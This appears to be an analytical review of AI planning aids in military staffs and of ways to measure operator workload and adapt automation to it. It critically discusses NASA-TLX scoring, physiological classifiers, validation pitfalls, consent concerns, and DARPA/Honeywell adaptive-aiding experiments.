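One correction can sometimes fix many plans. Air University reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. A developer could make that change once, whereas commanders commenting on individual plans might repeat the same complaint for days.

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the best-known figures, which come from the third experiment. The best tool's plans were 97% viable and took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. But Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that the winning company had cleaned up the data before its software received the problem, and that the whole effort was a two-week sprint. "Viable" means only that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available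 aircraft, a much lower standard than being the plan a commander would want. One operator described some of the drafts as about "80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. It is not established that any tool learned from operators' work on the remaining 20%.

The staff college wargame shows a different kind of feedback, in which the people did the learning. On one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies attacked more than five enemy companies, and the model reported that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked why. The model's answer was that it had assumed fully effective air and artillery support, while the officers had unconsciously assumed very little. They ran the turn again with different assumptions:

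| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Fully available | Fully available | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This shows that the model responded sensibly to its inputs. Small Wars Journal goes further and says it proved that the model's original logic was sound, but the 75% figure could still be wrong. The exchange did expose a hidden assumption, which a simple "reject" button would not have done.

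Feedback is less useful if the machine has already shaped what people think. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a language model's first plan ignored resource limits. The team built on the plan and found the flaw only after half an hour, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but they recommend that people think a problem through before consulting the machine. That would fit well with Corbett's proposal, since the machine could then learn from a plan it had not influenced.

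Soldiers have since used COA-GPT itself. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its use in July at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise in California. Leaders at several levels could direct the system by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory says soldiers' feedback will help refine the software, which suggests that developers will make changes between exercises. The article was published during the exercise and gives no results.

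Larger systems are also being developed. DefenseScoop (2025) reported a contract for Thunderforge, a set of AI planning tools intended first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, their proposal for South Korea, that there is little public evidence about how well such systems work.

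### Conflicting feedback, staff rotation and broken communications

When several people disagree about a plan, a majority vote can discard good information. Suppose one adviser picks the better of two plans 90% of the time and two others each do 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time, so the commander would do better to listen to the first adviser alone.

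A machine could estimate how reliable each person's feedback is. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), also from the Army Research Laboratory, does this from the pattern of agreement in a group, without knowing the right answers. In most cases, this produced better behaviour than training on a majority vote, especially when some people were much more reliable than others. It could also identify a minority with consistently different preferences. But the people were simulated, in groups of 7, 11 or 15, and were judging how simulated robots walked. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a way to choose the most informative questions for a group whose members vary in reliability.

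Both of the method's main assumptions look doubtful in a headquarters. It assumes that people make independent mistakes, but staff officers hear the same briefings and may hesitate to contradict a general. It also assumes that the majority is broadly right, but a junior supply officer may be the only person who knows that the fuel hasn't arrived. A general's rank confers the authority to decide how much risk to accept, but not better information about the fuel. A planning system would have to treat decisions about risk and knowledge of the facts as separate kinds of feedback, and the preference formula combines them into a single score.

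Staff rotation causes a similar problem over time. Madison and colleagues hope that a system could preserve expertise when people leave. But along with useful knowledge, such as which roads flood in spring, the system will have learned the old commander's taste for risk, which the new commander may not share. Staff would need to remove the old preferences without losing the useful knowledge. COA-GPT's approach makes this easier because written comments are easy to read and delete, while a preference stored in a model's weights is hard even to find.

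Broken communications make both problems worse. COA-GPT's 2024 version relied on OpenAI's models, which a cut-off unit could not reach. AGAMOTTO runs on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 that a unit could keep with it, but a local copy learns only from the people nearby. If headquarters decides to save vehicles instead of time while a battalion is out of contact, the battalion's copy will keep recommending fast plans that lose more vehicles. When contact returns, someone also has to decide which copy's lessons to keep. Madison and colleagues want systems that predict what separated units will do, but note that existing methods handle only simple restrictions on communication, such as fixed delays or limits on distance. Richards and Arrington warn armies that hope to cut staff that spare people help a headquarters survive when its network links fail.

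## Measuring an operator's workload and attention

Commanders' comments on a plan give a machine information about their judgement. Workload is harder to report, because operators may not notice it rising and seldom have time to describe it. Software can collect information about workload through questions, logs of how operators work, or signals from their bodies.

All three methods are indirect, and researchers disagree about what the methods measure. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 68 definitions of mental workload. Some refer only to the task's demands and others to the effort a person puts in, so two measures can disagree even when both work properly.

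### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Researchers at NASA developed it over three years and more than 40 experiments. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100:

- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took
- temporal demand: how much time pressure they felt
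- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

The performance scale runs from "good" on the left to "poor" on the right, so a high number means a bad result. NASA acknowledges in its instructions that this order "has been confusing for some people".

The person also sees every possible pair of the six scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is

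Σ(weight × rating)/15

summed over all six scales. Dividing by 15 gives an average, because the weights always add up to 15.

Suppose an imagery analyst has spent an hour checking a model's vehicle detections before a deadline.

| Scale | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 280 |
| Frustration | 3 | 65 | 195 |
| Effort | 2 | 60 | 120 |
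| Performance | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 1,035 |

Her score is 1,035/15 = 69. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 54 in her case. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) warns that the two averages can differ greatly in specific cases. Much of the gap between her scores comes from physical demand, which hardly applies to someone at a desk. Leaving that scale out raises the simple average to 63.

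Babaei and colleagues call the weighting obsolete and recommend the simple average. They point out that the most important scale can count for at most a third of the score (5/15), even when it dominates the task.

Fighter pilots' ratings suggest that a shorter workload questionnaire would often be enough. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed 711 simulator missions by 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots. They compared how shorter versions and the full unweighted score ranked the missions, using a correlation in which 1 means an identical order. Mental demand alone reached 0.75. Adding time pressure and frustration raised this to 0.83, and using every scale except physical demand gave 0.98. These figures are high partly because each short version is part of the full score. They show that a short version can replace the full one,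 but not that either measures workload correctly.

A score of 69 is also hard to interpret by itself. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, with large differences between fields, and two groups who only waited still scored 12.0 and 14.8. A rise from 60 to 80 doesn't mean a third more workload, because ratings don't increase in proportion to the load. Comparing one analyst's scores on similar tasks is safer than comparing two analysts' scores.

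The questionnaire doesn't have to interrupt the work. In helicopter and supervisory-control simulations, NASA found that people who rated their workload afterwards, while watching a replay, gave much the same answers as they had during the task. An analyst could rate their workload the same way, using a screen recording.

### One question or one button

Even a quick questionnaire takes too long to repeat between batches of corrections. If an analyst checks 200 batches in a shift and a questionnaire with six ratings takes 30 seconds, answering after every batch would take 100 minutes. A single two-second tap after each batch would take less than seven minutes in total.

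The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a single question about how heavy the workload is now, which people can answer aloud. Repeating it during a task shows when the load peaked. An analyst with 50 quiet minutes and ten frantic ones might give the whole hour a moderate NASA-TLX score, which would hide the frantic period. *Investigating the Task Load* cites earlier research suggesting that a single rating estimates workload well, but favours the full procedure because it gives more detail.

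The button that Michael and colleagues propose ("too little, too much, or fine") records less information than a rating but is easier to act on. A rating of 30 out of 100 doesn't show whether the analyst wants more work, whereas "too little" does. That is enough for a tool like GRAIT to change the size of the next batch, but not to identify the cause of the problem.

An overloaded analyst is also probably the least likely to answer questions, even though that is when the answers matter most. Software could treat a missing answer as a sign of overload, but the analyst may just have stepped away from the desk.

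### What the operator does

An interactive tool can count corrections without asking the analyst anything. If the analyst moves eight points out of ten, the batch was probably hard work. Michael and colleagues suggest experiments on how load rises with the number of corrections. But a low count can mean either that the model did well or that the analyst has stopped checking. Timing helps a little to distinguish the two, since an analyst who approves 40 points in three seconds can't have looked at them all.

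Response time has a similar problem, because operators can slow down when a task is harder or when they have been doing it for longer. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Wearables Help Move Cognitive Workload Studies to the Field* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of its research staff watched a gauge for small and large changes in two 15-minute sessions. They reacted more slowly in the more demanding session, but they also slowed over time in both sessions.

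Performance on the main task often changes too late to be useful, because people can keep their results steady by trying harder until they have no capacity left. The National Academies make the related point that the aim is to predict when demands will exceed soldiers' capability, which takes more than a record of how well they are doing.

A second task can reveal how much capacity an operator has left. An analyst might press a key whenever a tone sounds while she checks images. If she starts missing tones, she probably has little attention to spare. The result depends on the second task chosen, because two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a listening task do. An analyst whose eyes are fully occupied may still hear every tone. The second task also adds work, so outside the laboratory it would be better to use something the operator has to do anyway, such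 as acknowledging messages.

Attention is particularly easy to misread. In *Quantifying and Predicting Human Performance for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Ma-Wyatt, Fidock and Abbass had people look for UN food bags while controlling a simulated robotic vehicle. Participants found more bags when supervising the vehicle than when driving it remotely, as one would expect if driving took more attention. But they also found more bags along the vehicle's path than off to the side, so they may have missed some only because they were looking elsewhere. An eye tracker can record where someone looks, but van Erp, Reschke and colleagues point out in *Brain Performance Enhancement for Military Operators* that it can't show whether the person took in what was in front of them.

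### What body signals record

Body signals have the advantage of being continuous. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and earlier reviews. The table shows how each signal usually changes with workload and the main factors that can imitate or hide that change. EEG bands are ranges of brain-wave frequency, measured in cycles per second (Hz).

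| Signal | Usual change as load rises | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider | Light, direction of gaze |
| Blinks | Fewer in visual tasks | Fatigue, which increases them again |
| Heart rate | Faster | Movement, stress, heat |
| Heart-rate variability | Lower | Breathing, movement, stress, short recordings |
| Skin conductance | Higher, because of sweat | Stress, heat, movement |
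| Breathing rate | Faster | Speech, posture, movement |
| EEG theta, 4–8 Hz, front of head | Stronger | Movement, muscle activity |
| EEG alpha, 8–12 Hz | Weaker | Fatigue |
| EEG beta, 13–30 Hz | Stronger in some studies | General engagement, muscle activity |

Changes in brightness make it difficult to infer an imagery analyst's workload from her pupil size. When she turns from a dark radar image to a white page of text, her pupils shrink, even if the text is harder work. Software would have to correct for the brightness of whatever she was looking at.

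Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure, RMSSD, takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 40. The squares average about 2,567, so RMSSD is about 51 milliseconds. A lower RMSSD might indicate a heavier workload. Real recordings need far more than four heartbeats. Alsanousi and Prabhu describe an assembly study with 27 usable recordings in which RMSSD was not related to workload, possibly because the task was too short.

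*Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) used five-minute blocks to give body signals time to respond to a change in workload. An analyst using an interactive tool may finish a batch of ten shoreline points in 20 seconds, long before her heart rate could show that the batch was too hard. Slow signals are therefore better suited to setting the pace over an hour than to choosing the size of the next batch.

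The best-supported signals are fairly weak when used alone. According to Alsanousi and Prabhu, theta strength shifts by about 0.68 standard deviations under load, and pupil size by about 0.72 in educational tasks. As a rough guide, if readings from easy and hard periods formed two bell curves that far apart, the best single cut-off would classify about 63 or 64% of periods correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

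Combining signals can improve on this if the signals have different sources of error. Pupil size and heart rate are a sensible pair, since light affects pupil size and movement affects heart rate. Heart rate and skin conductance are less useful together because stress and heat raise both.

The most thorough recent comparison is *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center and the German Air Force's centre for aerospace medicine. Fourteen airline pilots did an hour of simplified flying in an Airbus simulator. They heard a series of headings and had to set either the latest one or the one from one, two or three steps earlier. This gave four levels of difficulty, and so six pairs of levels to compare.

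| Measure | Pairs of levels it distinguished |
|---|---|
| One-question workload rating | 6 of 6 |
| Oxygen use in the left front of the brain | 5 of 6 |
| Heart rate | 4 of 6 |
| Frontal theta | 3 of 6 |
| Accuracy in setting the headings | 3 of 6 |
| Skin conductance | 1 of 6 |
| Breathing rate | 1 of 6 |
| RMSSD, alpha, gaze, reaction time to altitude changes | 0 of 6 |

A single spoken rating did better than eight kinds of sensor, which is a strong argument for asking people. But the comparison probably overstates the rating's advantage, because the pilots knew which rule they were following and may have partly rated how difficult it was supposed to be. With only 14 pilots, the study could also have missed small effects in the other signals. The differences are also between group averages. Average heart rate was about eight beats a minute faster at the hardest level than at the easiest,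 but standing up can raise one person's heart rate by as much.

### Training a workload classifier

A workload classifier learns from examples in much the same way as a classifier of radar images:

1. Volunteers do easy and hard versions of a task while sensors record them.
2. Software removes blinks, muscle noise and other disturbances, and cuts the recording into short periods.
3. It calculates features for each period, such as average pupil size or theta strength.
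4. The researchers label each period, usually "easy" or "hard".
5. The classifier learns which combinations of features go with which label.

The fourth step is less reliable than it looks. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), a study with 11 participants, labelled its data by how hard the researchers had made the task, not by how hard participants found it. If a participant found the "hard" version easy, their data would have been mislabelled. The researchers also collected NASA-TLX ratings but didn't compare them with the classifier's output.

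*Synheart Capacity* (2026), which used recordings of 21 people doing office tasks, left periods with interruptions out of the training labels for effort because it was unclear how much effort they involved. This improved accuracy by 7.3%. But analysts are often interrupted, and a classifier used in their work has to estimate effort during those periods too.

### Why accuracy falls, and how to test for it

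A classifier that works well on the people whose data trained it may do badly on anyone else. One analyst's heart may beat 55 times a minute at rest and another's 80, so a rate of 75 means something different for each. The same analyst's readings also change from day to day with sleep, coffee, room temperature and the position of the sensors. In Hamann and colleagues' experiment, the pilots' average fatigue rating rose from 1.64 to 2.93 within the hour.

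A classifier can also misjudge workload when the task changes. If the hard version of the training task involved more talking, the classifier may have learned to recognise the breathing pattern of speech. It would then underestimate the load on an analyst who works in silence.

Careless testing hides all this. Suppose researchers cut each volunteer's recording into 60 periods, shuffle everyone's periods together, and keep a fifth of them for testing. Nearly every test period then has a neighbour in the training data from the same person and the same few minutes, so the classifier can score well by recognising the person and the moment. If everyone does the easy version of the task first, the classifier may also just learn that people get warmer and sweatier as a session goes on. The speech-workload study varied the task order to guard against this.

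In a proper test, the training data excludes whatever will be new in real use, whether that is a person, a day or a task. If the classifier will be used on new analysts, researchers should train it on some people and test it on others. If one analyst will use it for months, they can train it on her early sessions and test it on whole later days. If it will be used on a new type of work, they should keep an entire task for testing. They must also not use the test data to choose features or settings. The software can still adjust for an analyst's resting heart rate, as long as it measures that rate before the session it will classify.

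*Synheart Capacity* used the first kind of test. It trained a classifier on 20 people, tested it on the 21st, and repeated this until each person had been the test case. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly in each category, averaged 0.711, with a standard deviation of 0.135 between people. Guessing would score 0.5, and the classifier would score only about 0.58 for someone one standard deviation below the average.

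Even the average would cause many false alarms. Suppose a shift has 100 five-minute periods and the analyst is overloaded in ten of them. A classifier that is right 71% of the time for both overloaded and other periods would catch about seven of the ten, but it would also flag about 26 of the other 90. Nearly four in five alerts would be wrong, which matters a lot if the software takes work away whenever it detects overload.

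Training a separate model for each person doesn't always help. In *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification*, Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich (2025) recorded ten university students doing set tasks and tasks of their own choice, and general models did better than personal ones. One possible reason is that a personal model has much less data to learn from. A general model that adjusts for each person's resting signals may be a better starting point.

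### Studies of soldiers and pilots

*Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier*, a March 2025 report by NATO researchers Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues, examines which measures would work for soldiers on foot. It finds little research in realistic settings where people move around a lot, and many existing methods do not work in large exercises. Most measures are usable indoors with low or moderate movement, so they should suit analysts at desks. The report recommends combining body signals, questionnaires and performance measures, and warns that their results will sometimes conflict.

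Studies of military pilots show that physiological measures of workload can disagree with pilots' own reports. Crijnen and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Optimizing Performance Based Training*, expected cognitive load in a fighter simulator to be higher in the first run of a session than in the last. Pilots reported less workload and performed better in the last run, but the physiological measure gave mixed results. The researchers thought large differences between pilots, and within the same pilot, might be the reason. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* (2026) also notes that heart-rate variability doesn't always change in proportion to reported workload, especially in very experienced pilots.

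Most published accuracies come from small groups in simulators. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* (2026) lists several earlier EEG studies:

- One classifier was 82.6% accurate on pilots who were not in its training data.
- Another reached about 86% with ten pilots, distinguishing normal, low and high workload.
- A third reached 75% with seven pilots and four mental states, where guessing would get about 25%.
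- A study of six military pilots in a virtual-reality simulator found theta the most useful signal, and its classifiers did best after adjusting for each pilot's baseline.

The first result is the most relevant to a system that must work for new staff. The others are hard to compare because they use different numbers of categories.

Some scores are much higher. Alsanousi and Prabhu report an AUC of 0.998 for a model of flight-task difficulty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's inputs included muscle activity, so it may partly have detected the hand movements that difficult manoeuvres require. Alsanousi and Prabhu warn that such figures may reflect ideal conditions, and they found few full tests in the field.

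Field equipment is improving. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used EEG recordings from 22 pilots in real aircraft, with only six dry electrodes. The Georgia Tech Research Institute measured brain oxygen in ten people on a moving helicopter seat and found no significant difference between moving and sitting still. This is encouraging, but a test with ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

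*Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* (2025) found few or no military examples of models that predict cognitive outcomes from wearable sensors. None of the studies above tested imagery analysts. The office workers in *Synheart Capacity*, though civilians, are probably a closer match for these analysts than fighter pilots are.

### Intrusiveness, consent and careers

An operator might reasonably object to wearing sensors all day. Ma-Wyatt and colleagues want measures that don't interfere with the task, run continuously, detect the changes that matter, react quickly and let the operator move freely. They conclude that eye tracking and EEG best meet these requirements, because heart rate and skin signals are usually too slow. However, an EEG headset is more of a burden than a watch. The Georgia Tech Research Institute describes its wireless sensors as "pretty comfortable" once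 in place, but its evidence comes from two 15-minute sessions, which is weak evidence of comfort over an eight-hour shift.

Consent is harder to secure in the armed forces than in a university, because the person asking may also write the operator's next appraisal. The fighter pilots gave written consent to take part in the study, but they had filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaires as part of mandatory training. Finnish guidelines did not require prior ethics approval for reusing those records. Workload ratings are fairly harmless, but the same arrangement would be more troubling with recordings of brain activity.

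Ma-Wyatt and colleagues plan a system in which a convoy commander sees workload indicators based on an operator's EEG and eye movements. If the operator is struggling, the commander can add a second person or let an AI assistant take over some of the work. This could prevent accidents, and a commander has a legitimate interest in knowing when an operator is overloaded. But the plan includes no limits on who else can see the indicators, how long anyone keeps them, or whether the operator can refuse.

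The most serious concern is that these measurements could be used in personnel decisions. Van Erp and colleagues list personnel selection among the possible military uses of brain measurements, since these might help predict how well someone copes with stress or too much information. If records collected to adjust a screen could also decide a promotion, operators would have good reason to press "fine" when they were overloaded, and the tool would adapt to false information. The measurements also aren't reliable enough for personnel decisions, because their accuracy varies so much from one person to the next.

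The safeguards in the research are fairly general. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* calls for larger and more varied tests, checks of reliability across demographic groups, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions, because a wrong estimate could trigger the wrong intervention or none. Access to some of Hamann and colleagues' data is also restricted. The German Aerospace Center published its share, but the German Air Force releases its share only to researchers who qualify to see confidential records.

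Operators would need stronger protection in daily use. The software could calculate the workload estimate on the operator's own computer, use it to adjust the task and then delete the recording. A written rule could keep the estimates out of personnel files, and operators could have the right to switch the sensors off without giving a reason and use a button instead. Researchers need to keep recordings to test a classifier across days and people, but they could collect those separately, from volunteers whose commanders don't learn who took part.

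## Changing the machine's behaviour when the operator is overloaded

Measuring an operator's workload helps the operator only if the software acts on the measurement, as it does in adaptive aiding. Researchers have tried adaptive aiding in simulated drone flights, infantry tasks and pilot training, but rarely with people who are correcting a learning model.

### The control loop

Adaptive aiding works rather like a thermostat:

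1. The software measures the operator's workload, from a button, their behaviour or their body signals.
2. It compares the measurement with a threshold.
3. If the load is too high, it makes the task easier. If the load is very low, it may hand some work back.
4. It measures again to find out whether the change worked.

In *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, Stephens, Dehais and colleagues at NASA and the French aerospace institute ISAE add a second, slower loop around this one. The fast loop responds to passing changes, while the slow loop follows the longer trend and selects which kind of help the fast loop should use. For example, if a morning of smaller batches has not reduced an analyst's load, the slow loop might give one of her tasks to the machine.

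Stephens and colleagues point out that a demanding task only produces a high workload while the person is still trying to do it. Someone who has given up may look relaxed in the sensor data, and a simple feedback loop would then add more work. The software should at least check that the operator is still responding before it makes the task harder.

### What the software can change

| What changes | Example | Possible drawback |
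|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Five guesses at a time instead of ten | More waiting between batches |
| Pace | A new image every ten seconds instead of every five | A growing backlog |
| Alert format | A spoken warning instead of a message on a crowded screen | Speech can interrupt a radio call |
| Task order | Routine messages wait for a quiet period | The software may hold back something urgent |
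| Who does the task | The software fills in a form | The operator may know less about the situation |

Several of these ideas come from Augmented Cognition, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its manager, Dylan Schmorrow, gave examples in an interview with Avionics (2005). While a soldier was busy with a task that needed attention, the computer would hold back low- and medium-priority messages but still deliver urgent ones. If a driver's eyes were overloaded, the car would say "low on fuel" aloud instead of showing it on the dashboard.

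Any change to the screen can confuse the operator. In a drone path-planning simulator, Afergan (2014) changed only the visual elements that the operator had no reason to monitor. For an image analyst, changes are probably safest between batches, because a change during a batch could remove a point she is about to drag.

### An annotation tool that adjusts its batches

The numbers in this example are invented. An annotation tool starts with 16 guesses per batch and has the three-way workload button that Michael and colleagues propose. After "too much", the tool halves the batch. After "too little", it adds two guesses, and after "fine" it changes nothing. The analyst finds 16 too much, so she gets 8. That is too little, so she gets 10, which is fine, and the tool stays at 10 until she chooses "too much" or "too little" again.

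The tool reduces the batch size quickly and increases it slowly because a batch that is too small only makes the operator wait, while one that is too big may make her abandon the tool.

An analyst who presses "too much" may be tired, or the model may be doing badly. GRAIT sizes each batch to contain two expected errors, so with an estimated error rate of 0.2 it would normally show ten points. It could cut the next batch to five points either by lowering its limit to one expected error (1/0.2) or by doubling its estimated error rate (2/0.4). But if the analyst is merely tired, doubling the error rate makes the model's uncertainty estimates wrong. Her corrections can help to distinguish the two cases. The model is the problem if she has to move four of the five points, but probably not if she moves only one and still presses "too much".

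Now suppose the tool has a sensor instead of a button, and the sensor gives a workload reading from 0 to 100. For simplicity, assume the reading is always five times the batch size. With one threshold, the tool halves the batch if the reading is above 50 and otherwise adds two guesses. With two thresholds, it halves the batch if the reading is above 65, adds two guesses if it is below 45, and otherwise leaves the batch unchanged. In both cases, the tool rounds up when it halves an odd number.

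| Rule | Size of the first 12 batches |
|---|---|
| One threshold, immediate reading | 16, 8, 10, 12, 6, 8, 10, 12, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| One threshold, reading one batch late | 16, 16, 8, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 7, 4, 6 |
| Two thresholds, immediate reading | 16, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Two thresholds, reading one batch late | 16, 16, 8, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |

With one threshold, the batch size never settles, because every reading triggers a change. Late readings widen the swings, because the tool halves the batch again before it detects the effect of the first cut. A slow signal such as heart rate would cause this delay.

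With two thresholds, the batch size settles even when the reading is late, but only because the gap between them is wide enough. If the upper threshold were 55 instead of 65, a tool with a late reading would cut the batch again soon after it reached 12. Another remedy is to wait after each change until the readings reflect the new batch.

The three-way button has two thresholds, one between "too little" and "fine" and another between "fine" and "too much", while a classifier that sorts workload only into "low" and "high" has one.

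### Rules against false alarms

Stephens and colleagues warn that unnecessary help can do harm. Afergan dealt with this by changing the task only when the system's estimate of the operator's state had high confidence.

A simpler rule is to wait for two alerts in a row. If a classifier is right 71% of the time, in both overloaded and other periods, and its mistakes are independent, this rule would cut the false alarm rate from 29% to about 8% (0.29 × 0.29). It would also cut the detection rate for overload from 71% to about 50% (0.71 × 0.71). Real mistakes tend to persist because their causes, such as a hot room, persist, so the rule would probably remove fewer false alarms than this. It also adds a delay, which is itself a cause of oscillation.

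Some kinds of help need to continue after the operator's workload falls. The technology company Honeywell built a belt that guided soldiers through unfamiliar streets by vibrating on the side they should turn towards. It came on when the wearer's workload was high and stayed on until they reached safety, because switching it off as soon as the workload fell could have left them lost.

### Whether the timing of help matters

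Comparing adaptive aiding with no help shows whether the help is useful, but not whether measuring workload was worthwhile, since constant or randomly timed help might have worked just as well. The strictest comparison is a "yoked" one, in which each person in a second group is paired with someone in the first and receives help at exactly the same moments. Both groups get the same amount of help, but only the first gets it according to their own workload.

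The best-known drone experiment is *Performance enhancement in an uninhabited air vehicle task using psychophysiologically determined adaptive aiding* (Wilson and Russell, 2007). As Michael and colleagues describe it, operators did simulated drone tasks at different levels of difficulty, and a neural network learned to classify their workload from body signals. Wilson and Russell then used the network to decide when to help. Operators performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. Their performance improved most when Wilson and Russell set the level of difficulty that counted as "high" separately for each operator instead of using a group average.

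This is good evidence that timing can matter and that the same threshold shouldn't be used for everyone. It is less clear whether these findings apply to image analysis, because a drone keeps flying while its operator is overloaded, whereas an analyst tracing a lake can usually slow down without help from the software.

### Honeywell's experiments

Honeywell's work for DARPA produced much bigger claims. In *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (2005), Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues report that adaptive help could improve performance "by 100% or more". They tested 14 men, all average or better at first-person shooter games by their own rating, who played a platoon leader in a virtual city on a desktop computer. There were four kinds of intervention:

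- Task management: a scheduler delivered urgent messages, repeated ones the participant seemed not to have understood, and postponed the rest.
- Changing the format: the scheduler could show a message as text instead of sound, and the vibrating belt replaced some map reading.
- Offloading: software filled in most of a request to evacuate casualties.
- Sharing: software drew yellow boxes around possible enemy soldiers in surveillance photographs, while the participant kept looking too.

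The software used EEG, heart signals, pupil size, skin conductance and muscle activity to calculate several "gauges". It treated workload as high if any of three gauges was high, because different gauges worked for different people. This rule catches more overload but raises more false alarms. If each gauge gave a false alarm 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

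| Measure | Without help | With help | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages answered or obeyed correctly | 57 of 143 | 114 of 143 | 100% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 22 of 84 | 49 of 84 | 125% |
| Ambushes entered | 19 | 5 | 380% |
| Casualty questions answered correctly | 50 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 95% |
| Accuracy at identifying targets | 66.2% | 85% | 30% |

The improvements in messages and ambushes are large, but the percentages make them look larger. Correct responses to messages rose by 40 percentage points, from 40% to 80%, which is a 100% gain on a low starting point. The number of ambushes fell from 19 to 5, a drop of 74%, and the 380% figure comes from dividing 19 by 5.

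The measures also favoured the software. It filled in the casualty form with information it already had, so the perfect score partly reflects automatic copying. The scheduler's score is more convincing, because participants still had to understand each message and act on it.

The biggest problem is that Dorneich and colleagues compared adaptive help only with no help. They argue that constant help could be harmful, but they didn't test it in this experiment, or help at random times. This matters for the photograph task, which they designed to be so dull that people's attention would fade, with the boxes meant to make up for it. But people without help were as accurate at the end (66.2%) as at the start (65.8%). There was no average loss of attention to correct, so the improvement probably came from the boxes themselves. The software alone was 68% accurate. If these figures are shares of targets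 found, and the person and the software missed targets independently, together they would find about 89% (1 − 0.338 × 0.32). Leaving the boxes on all the time could therefore have produced the whole gain to 85%.

In the two city scenarios, participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly with and without the adaptive help, although about three-quarters of participants said the tasks were easier with it. The help seems to have improved their performance more than it reduced their effort.

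Honeywell did test timing in another experiment, which Ververs, Whitlow and colleagues describe in *Building Honeywell’s Adaptive System for the Augmented Cognition Program*. Participants stood in a laboratory with a prop rifle and shot at enemies in windows while keeping a running count of friends, foes and ammunition. When the gauges indicated that a participant's memory was full, the software delayed incoming messages. Compared with a random message schedule, this improved performance on the memory tasks by more than 150% and lowered reported workload. It is the company's strongest result on timing, but Ververs and colleagues don't report the number of participants or the scores behind the percentage.

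Even a random schedule may be too weak a baseline for judging adaptive aiding. Software that runs a virtual battle already records when shooting starts, so it could hold back messages during every firefight without measuring anyone's brain activity. To justify the sensors, adaptive aiding would have to do better than a sensible task-based rule like this one.

The last of the four evaluations had only six participants. In the seated part, they identified 87% of targets when messages were few and 46% when messages came quickly. With the software's help, the second figure rose only to 61%. They then repeated some of the tasks while moving outdoors, without the software's help, to test whether EEG recording worked there. In a separate outdoor test, a classifier distinguished three activities, including navigating and searching, with over 90% accuracy, but the classifier may have detected movement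 as much as mental load.

### Measuring without acting

Most later research stopped at the first step of the loop, measurement. Walcutt and Jeyanandarajan (2021), in *Objective Neurological Measurement for Learning*, searched for "EEG" paired with each of "learning", "education", "training" and "military", and reviewed the 100 most relevant abstracts from each search. They found 81 of the 400 useful for their purpose, but dropped 58 of those because the researchers had measured people without changing anything as a result.

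The remaining 23 include some work that also looks like measurement, such as a classifier that recognised with up to 77% accuracy whether students were paying attention. Many studied schoolchildren, students or other civilians, so the review is not really a count of military experiments. It reports one striking positive result, a 2020 study in which EEG-based feedback improved learning by 44% compared with standard feedback or an uninterrupted lecture. Jeyanandarajan founded a company that sells this sort of technology for education, which is a reason to be careful with the review's enthusiastic claims, though its main finding is that the evidence is thin.

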